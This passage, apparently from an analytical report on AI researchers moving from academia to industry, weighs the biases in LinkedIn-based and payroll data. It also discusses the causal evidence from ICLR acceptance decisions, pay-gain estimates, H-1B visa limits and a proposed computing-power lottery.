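The finding that about 70 percent of leavers remained in industry can draw on a full five years of follow-up only for people who left by 2016, because the data end in 2021.

### People without complete online profiles

Miserocchi and colleagues began with almost 900,000 author names and matched 276,600 of them to a single online profile each. Their final sample of roughly 150,000 people covers about one in six of the original names.

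Company researchers may be more likely than academics to have a profile, because recruiters use the site and academics can rely on a university web page. If a field were split evenly between companies and universities, but 60 percent of company researchers and 40 percent of academics had usable profiles, companies would appear to employ 60 percent of the field.

LinkedIn use varies between groups. Zhang and Vucetic looked for the profiles of 1,989 people who had graduated in science and technology subjects from one public university between 2002 and 2014. In 2015, 40 percent had one, with the share ranging from 30 percent in biochemistry to 51 percent in information science. The results are old, aren't specific to PhDs, and don't directly compare academics with company employees.

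The exit rate covers only academics who have profiles, so missing profiles distort it only if academics without profiles leave at a different rate. Academics who are thinking of leaving have more reason to create a profile. This could be part of why the exit rate is 5.9 percent in the profiles and 3.4 percent in the payroll data, although the two sources also cover different countries and fields.

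Matching by name and affiliation may also make movers easier to identify than people who have stayed in one place. When several profiles could fit an author, the researchers preferred those with more affiliations in common, and someone who has published from both a university and a company has two employers to match. Common names are harder to match to a single profile, which may be another reason the sample includes few people from China.

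Miserocchi and colleagues tested for one kind of reporting bias by comparing authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected. Those with accepted papers were no more likely to list a full-time job afterwards, so having a paper accepted doesn't seem to prompt people to update their profiles. The test doesn't show whether company employees and academics keep equally complete profiles.

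Blank years are a larger concern. About 65,900 times, a person listed at a university one year was listed in neither sector the next. The same happened about 17,900 times for people at companies. If a postdoc finishes in 2015, leaves 2016 blank and lists a company from 2017, the change would not count as a move to industry.

The net flow of 15,800 people towards industry would reverse only if more than 15,800 of the 17,900 who left companies for unknown destinations had joined universities, and almost none of the 65,900 who left universities for unknown destinations had joined companies. That is very unlikely. If a quarter of each group had moved to the other sector, the net flow to industry would rise to about 27,800.

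### Likely direction of the errors

| Source | Error | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Department survey | Unknown jobs of new PhDs | Industry's share is probably somewhat too low |
| Department survey | Changes in which departments reply | False rises or falls, except in a fixed group |
| Papers | Leavers stop publishing or appear as two people | Net flow to industry is too small |
| Payroll records | Missing contractors and students on stipends | Exit rate is too low |
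| Payroll records | Hospitals, government and nonprofits count as industry | Rate of leaving for companies is too high |
| Online profiles | Company employees may be likelier to have profiles | Industry's share is probably too high |
| Online profiles | Blank years after university jobs | Net flow to industry is probably too small |

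## Can the data show what causes the moves?

Even a complete and accurate record of every move would not show why people moved. The strongest causal evidence shows only that having a paper accepted at a leading AI conference makes a researcher more likely to join one of the six top technology firms. None of the available studies establishes why the total flow from universities to companies grew.

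### The argument from timing

Akcigit and colleagues connect the growth to two breakthroughs. The first was AlexNet, the neural network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. Top pay for AI researchers in industry began to climb steeply at about that time. The second was the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. From that year, young academics left for incumbent firms at a rising rate.

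Both connections are plausible. AlexNet showed what companies could gain by combining large image collections, fast chips and deep neural networks, which made research in the field more valuable to them. Transformers kept improving as their developers added data and computing power, and large established companies had plenty of both.

The dates fit less well on a closer look. Young researchers' exit rate began to climb faster after the recession ended in 2009, three years before AlexNet. ImageNet, the image collection used in the contest, came out in 2009, and Google set up its Google Brain laboratory in 2011. With so many candidate events, almost any turning point between 2009 and 2013 would fall near one. Akcigit and colleagues compare second jobs before and after 2017, a year they chose partly because moves to incumbents had begun to diverge then. The match between the event and the data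 therefore isn't an independent test.

Another problem is that a breakthrough reaches the whole country at once, so there are no unaffected AI researchers to compare with. Scientists in other fields are a partial substitute. For example, second jobs outside higher education became more common after 2016 among AI academics but not among researchers in general. However, pay, computing power and the number of company jobs probably all grew faster in AI than elsewhere, and their effects can't be separated with this comparison.

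Suppose that over ten years companies double their pay, buy ten times as much computing power and create twice as many research jobs, while the exit rate from universities rises from 2 to 3 percent. Higher pay could explain the whole increase, or computing power could, or each could explain half. The figures would fit equally well if universities trained many more AI students than they had posts for, and more people would have left even if company offers hadn't changed. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a place or a group in which one of these things changed and the others didn't.

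Pay is also partly a result of hiring. Companies raise pay when they want more researchers, in which case pay and moves rise together, but they also raise it when researchers become scarce, in which case pay rises as moves fall. *Market Forces in Academia* (Celerier, Vallee and Vasilenko, 2024) found that students' earnings after graduation affect faculty pay. A department whose professors get many company offers may therefore pay more than others and still lose more people, and a simple comparison of departments would make higher pay look like the reason professors leave.

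### Why more variables don't settle it

Jurowetzki and colleagues used the traits of people who moved to try to separate three possible causes. In "researcher-push", people who want a corporate career choose subjects that companies like. In "technology-push", researchers need data and equipment that universities lack. In "industry-pull", companies pick out the people they want. The researchers acknowledge that, without salary data, they can't distinguish the two kinds of push in practice.

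Their finding on deep learning is hard to attribute to one mechanism, because all three would lead deep-learning researchers to leave more often. They link the deep-learning variable to researcher-push and industry-pull when they introduce it, but later attribute the result to the two kinds of push.

The size of the result also depends on which other factors the model includes. When it included only seniority, sex, field and year, publishing on deep learning was associated with a 76 percent higher chance of moving in a given year. When the model also included citations, number of papers and co-authorship ties, the figure fell to 19 percent. The association between moving and having co-authors in industry changed from positive to negative.

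The data fit two explanations of the role citations play, and the right figure depends on which is true. If able people happen to choose deep learning and companies want able people, citations are a rival explanation and the model should include them. But if working on deep learning earns a researcher more citations, which then attract companies, including citations removes part of the effect the model is supposed to measure.

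### Accepted and rejected papers at ICLR

The same problem affects the link between AI papers and jobs at top firms, since students who already want such a job may choose to write AI papers. An ideal experiment would take researchers with the same ability and ambitions and publish the work of a random half. Miserocchi and colleagues found something close to this at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three most prominent AI conferences. Since 2017, ICLR has made all its submissions public, including rejected ones, with the referees' scores and the final decisions.

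Three or four referees score each paper, with a 6 meaning marginal acceptance, and an editor then decides. Editors accepted more than 80 percent of papers with an average score above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. For papers in between, the decision depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, had some papers judged twice in 2014, a second editor rejected about 60 percent of those the first had accepted.

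ICLR has no fixed cutoff score, and editors also use their own judgement, so the chance of acceptance rises smoothly with the score and doesn't jump at 6. The obvious design, comparing papers just above a cutoff with papers just below it, therefore fails here.

Miserocchi and colleagues used difference-in-differences instead:

effect of acceptance = change in the share of accepted authors at top firms − change in the share of rejected authors at top firms

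The study uses each author's first submission to ICLR and leaves out anyone who already worked at a top firm the year before the conference. Both groups therefore start with no one at a top firm, and the estimate for any later year is roughly the difference between the shares of each group working at one that year.

Accepted authors had better papers than rejected ones, so a raw comparison of the two groups would mislead. The most common score for each paper averaged 6.3 for accepted authors and 4.0 for rejected ones. Accepted authors were also slightly younger and more likely to be students or postdocs. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore estimated each author's chance of acceptance, p, from the paper's scores, the number of co-authors, and the author's age, sex, education, publications and earlier jobs. They counted each accepted author once and each rejected author p ÷ (1 − p) times, which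 gives more weight to rejected authors who had a better chance of acceptance. A rejected author with an 80 percent chance counts as four people, and one with a 20 percent chance counts as a quarter of a person.

They then adjusted the weights until the two groups' averages matched exactly. After this, the most common score averaged 6.3 in both groups, the average age was 30.6, and 49 percent of each group were students or postdocs. The method needs some overlap between the groups, because if a paper is so good that no editor would reject it, there is no similar rejected paper to compare it with.

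One year after the conference, acceptance had raised the share of authors working at a top firm by about 3 percentage points. In the following two years, the increase was between 4.5 and 6.7 points. Without the weights, the increase was about 2 points.

| Where the author was the year before | People | Average increase over the next three years (points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere except a top firm | 5,666 | 4.4 | 1.5 to 7.2 |
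| Student or postdoc | 3,082 | 5.7 | 1.2 to 10.3 |
| Employed in academia | 1,313 | 1.7 | −0.2 to 3.6 |
| Another company | 1,271 | 4.2 | −1.6 to 9.9 |

*Effect of acceptance on working at a top firm, from the weighted estimates of Miserocchi and colleagues. The numbers of people and margins of error are calculated from their observation counts and standard errors.*

Miserocchi and colleagues describe a sample of about 18,000 authors who first submitted between 2017 and 2020. The estimates seem to be based on only 5,666 people, since there are 50,994 yearly observations and nine years per person. The larger total probably includes authors who first submitted in 2021 to 2023, whom the data can't follow for three years. The smaller sample leaves wide margins of error for the subgroups but doesn't undermine the main result.

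The effect is clearest for students and postdocs, growing from 4.3 points after one year to 9.4 after three. It is weakest for people already employed in universities, the group most relevant to concerns about departing professors. Miserocchi and colleagues interpret the estimate for this group as evidence that top firms also poach experienced faculty, but the margin of error for its three-year average just includes zero.

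### What acceptance changes

An accepted paper could help a researcher get hired. Employers can see that experts liked the work, and the researcher can attend a conference where companies recruit. Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, which gets them a booth, and many hold recruiting events.

Miserocchi and colleagues tested whether meeting recruiters matters by looking at sponsors outside the six top firms, since not all of these sponsors attend every year. Acceptance raised a student or postdoc's chance of joining one of these companies within a year by about one percentage point, but there was no increase for companies that had sponsored ICLR only in the year before or after. If an accepted paper helped only as a signal to employers, companies that missed the conference should have hired more accepted researchers too. Meeting recruiters therefore seems to account for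 a small part of the effect, since most of the increase was at the top firms, which attend almost every year.

Among students and postdocs, acceptance moved men toward top firms and women mostly toward tenure-track jobs. For men, it raised the chance of working at a top firm by 1.8 points in the year of the conference and by 9.4 points three years later. It did not raise their chance of a tenure-track job. For women, the chance of working at a top firm rose by 2.8 points in the first year, but the effect then disappeared. Their chance of a tenure-track job rose by 4 points in the conference year and by 7 points in the next two.

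Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities' efforts to hire more women may explain this. Women may also have preferred academic jobs, or top firms may have given less weight to their papers. The study can't separate these explanations because it records the jobs people took but not the offers they turned down. The numbers are also small, since only about 220 of the women had papers accepted and 7 points amounts to about 15 people. Still, the result counts against the idea that success in AI research pushes everyone towards companies, because the same kind of paper seems to have helped some people get company jobs and others get professorships.

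### The assumption of parallel careers

The design assumes that accepted and rejected authors with the same scores and backgrounds would have joined top firms at the same rate if they had all received the same decision. Nobody can check this directly, because it would require knowing what accepted authors would have done after a rejection.

The groups may still differ in ability. Miserocchi and colleagues matched the most common and lowest scores but not the average, which remained 0.38 points higher for accepted authors after weighting. Editors also read the papers and the referees' comments, so they could recognise good work that the scores did not reflect. If recruiters recognised it too, they would have hired some of these authors even if their papers had been rejected, so the estimate would be too high.

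Connections could have the same effect. Suppose a student writes a paper with a Google researcher who contributes computing power and later recommends the student for a job. The collaboration makes the paper more likely to be accepted and the student more likely to get a job at Google, even if acceptance itself has no effect on hiring. The matched characteristics include the number of co-authors but not where they work.

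A student's stage in the PhD is also a concern, because a final-year student may write a more polished paper than a second-year student and will start work sooner. Matching on age helps, but students of the same age can be at different stages.

Researchers often defend this kind of assumption by showing that the two groups followed the same trend before the event. That check is weaker than usual here because the weights force the groups to match on employment at top firms in each of the three years before the conference. It also provides little evidence about students, most of whom had not yet taken the kind of job that the study measures.

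The estimate could also be too low, because authors can revise a rejected paper and publish it at another conference a few months later. Part of the comparison group has then published too, so the study measures the benefit of being accepted at ICLR on the first attempt, which is smaller than the benefit of publishing at all.

### Who gets hired and how many

If the assumption holds, the study shows that a publication affects which researchers top firms hire, so students' own career plans can't fully explain the link between AI papers and jobs at these firms. The study doesn't explain why the total number of hires grew.

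Suppose the top firms have ten jobs, and 200 equally good researchers apply. A conference accepts papers by 100 of them, and the firms hire seven of those and three of the others. Acceptance has raised a researcher's chance of a job from 3% to 7%. But if the conference had rejected everyone, the firms might have used another signal and still hired ten people. In that case, the study would find that publishing had a large effect on who was hired, even though it had no effect on how many were hired.

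Publications might affect the number of jobs, if companies expand whenever they find more good candidates. Testing this would require comparing whole groups, such as research fields whose conferences suddenly accepted many more papers and fields whose conferences didn't. Comparing individuals who compete for the same jobs can't show whether the total number of jobs changed.

### What the 63 percent pay gain measures

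Akcigit and colleagues estimated the 63 percent pay gain of AI researchers who left for industry by applying a causal design to the payroll records.

They compare professors who left for companies with professors who changed university, because people who change jobs tend to get a raise. A comparison with professors who stayed put would mix the benefit of joining a company with the benefit of changing jobs at all.

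Akcigit and colleagues used a "stacked" difference-in-differences method. They built a separate comparison for each year from 2004 to 2018, then combined the comparisons into one dataset and estimated an average. The 2010 comparison, for example, compares people who left academia that year with people of the same age who publish in the same field and moved only between universities. Keeping the years separate avoids the common mistake of comparing people who left in 2010 with people who left in 2006, whose pay may still be rising because of their own move. That would distort the result.

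They also dropped the last year before each move, because people looking for a job may work and earn less than usual, which would make the later raise look too large. In the two earlier years they checked, the pay of the two groups had moved almost in parallel. After the move, the leavers' relative gain grew from 34 percent in the first year to 63 percent three years later.

The two groups were on similar paths but at different levels. Converted to yearly dollars, pay before the move was about $57,000 for leavers and about $90,000 for people who changed university. Leavers also published less, averaging 2.1 papers a year compared with 3.4. A 63 percent gain on their lower starting pay would put leavers only about 3 percent above the others three years later. The typical leaver in this comparison was therefore paid much less than a star professor, and many were probably postdocs or junior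 staff. Their pay might have risen quickly in academia too if they had won a faculty post.

Like the study's estimate for publishing, this one leaves out anyone who returned to a university within four years. That probably excludes some of the less successful moves, so the average gain for everyone who left could be smaller.

### Would higher academic pay have kept them?

Large pay gains among people who left don't show that they left for the money, or how many would have stayed for a raise. The gains are also a poor guide to what the people who stayed could have earned, because people with good offers are more likely to accept them.

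A simple rule makes the difference clear. Assume that a researcher leaves when

company pay − university pay + value of the company job's other advantages > 0

where the last term is in dollars a year and is negative for someone who prefers university life. Take two professors who each earn $150,000 and have an offer of $245,000, a gain of 63 percent. The first values the company's computing power at $40,000 a year, and would stay only if the university raised her salary by $135,000. The second would give up $80,000 a year for academic freedom, so a raise of just over $15,000 would keep him. Both leave, and payroll records show the same gain for each.

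Predicting the effect of higher academic pay requires knowing how many people resemble the second professor. The payroll study can't show this because it has data only on pay. It shows that a raise usually came with the move, as one would expect if money mattered. But someone who moved only for computing power would also have got a raise, because the companies with the most computing power tend to pay well.

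### Records of competing offers

Records of job offers could help measure how much computing power influences moves, if they include the offers people declined. If professors often turn down an extra $100,000 from companies with little computing power but accept the same sum from companies with a lot of it, computing power matters. Payroll records don't allow this comparison because they contain only the jobs people took.

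COACHE, a research group at Harvard that surveys university faculty, has collected similar data. Between 2016 and 2023, 52 universities gave it lists of faculty who had left or whom they had persuaded to stay, many of them after a formal outside offer. Of 9,042 people, 3,631 answered its survey. Salary was the most common primary factor, named by 43 percent, followed by the quality of colleagues at 33 percent. About 13 percent had sought an outside offer only to improve their terms at their own university, so some of the offers in such records were never likely to lead to a departure.

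The survey provides little evidence about moves to companies. It covers all academic subjects, and 89 percent of those who considered leaving looked at jobs at other academic institutions. The other 10 percent or so includes people who looked at government, nonprofit work and private practice as well as industry.

COACHE also gives a reason to be cautious about stated motives. In a 2014 study, O'Meara and colleagues asked administrators and former faculty at one university why faculty had left. Administrators most often said "better opportunities" (37 percent). Of the former faculty, 69 percent blamed the work environment, and only 8 percent named better opportunities, location or family as the main reason. A dean who says researchers left for AI companies because of pay may be right, but the researchers might give a different reason.

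### Sudden changes in pay

A change in university pay unrelated to company offers would give a more direct test. Falch studied a wage premium given to some teachers in Norwegian schools and found that it reduced the chance of a voluntary departure by about six percentage points. Similarly, if a state suddenly raised or froze its professors' salaries, researchers could compare how many computing faculty left for companies there and in other states.

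*Monopsony in Academia and the Gender Pay Gap* (Yu and Flores-Lagunes, 2024) is the nearest study of professors. It followed 8,089 tenured and tenure-track faculty at eight University of California campuses from 2010 to 2018. Able professors earn more and also get more outside offers, so a simple comparison of pay and departures would mislead. Yu and Flores-Lagunes therefore used two instruments, the campus's revenue and the university's official salary scale for each rank and field. An instrument here is something that shifts a professor's pay but should not otherwise affect the decision to leave.

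In the simple comparison, professors paid 1 percent more were about 1.6 percent less likely to leave. The response estimated with the instruments was much stronger. Yu and Flores-Lagunes estimate that professors are worth 7 percent more to the university than it pays them, which under their formula implies that a 1 percent raise cuts the chance of leaving by about 7 percent. If 10 percent of professors would otherwise leave over the period, the raise would lower that to about 9.3 percent. The gap between the two estimates shows how much selection can hide the effect of pay.

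This result is a poor guide to moves to AI companies. Of the 812 professors who left, more than 90 percent went to other universities and some of the rest stopped working or became self-employed, so at most about 50, across all subjects, went to companies, government or other outside employers. A professor choosing between two universities is comparing similar jobs, so a small difference in pay can decide the choice. A company job differs in many more ways and may pay several times as much, so the same raise would probably keep fewer professors from leaving.

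### A sudden limit on company hiring

A 2004 change in US visa rules has come closest to affecting hiring in one sector but not the other. Many foreign graduates need an H-1B visa to work in the United States. The yearly limit on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000, which made it much harder for companies to hire these graduates. Universities were exempt from the limit. Citizens of Canada, Mexico, Chile, Singapore and Australia could use other visas, so they serve as a comparison group.

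Amuedo-Dorantes and Furtado (2019), in *Settling for Academia?*, used this difference to study people who had come to the United States as students. Those who graduated after the change and depended on the H-1B became 7.1 percentage points more likely to work in academia, relative to the comparison group. Across the whole sample, 23 percent of H-1B-dependent graduates worked in academia. More of those who graduated after the change also took academic jobs outside the subject they had studied, which suggests that some had wanted company jobs and settled for a university.

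Such a shift in shares could also happen if graduates who wanted company jobs left the country. Amuedo-Dorantes and Furtado found that the number working in academia grew, while the number at companies did not change significantly, so emigration is unlikely to be the main explanation.

This is good evidence that the supply of company jobs affects how many people work in universities, even when universities don't change what they offer. It fits the view that company growth drew researchers away. But the study covers graduates in all subjects, and people with bachelor's and professional degrees drove the result, along with students in science and technology. It doesn't establish an effect for people with PhDs, let alone those with PhDs in AI. The comparison group is also small, at 536 people against 9,090. It would be worth applying the same method to the payroll records, since more than half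 of the AI researchers in American industry were born abroad.

### A test of computing power

No study seems to have measured whether access to computing power keeps researchers in universities. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, could provide a test. If more good teams apply than the programme can support, it could choose by lottery among those that its reviewers rate about equally. Five years later, researchers could compare the share of winners and losers who had left for companies. The lottery would not affect salaries or the number of company jobs, so a lower exit rate among the winners would be evidence that computing power matters. Equal rates would suggest that the extra computing time had made little difference, though that could be because a grant of a few dozen GPUs is too small to compete with what a large company can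 offer.
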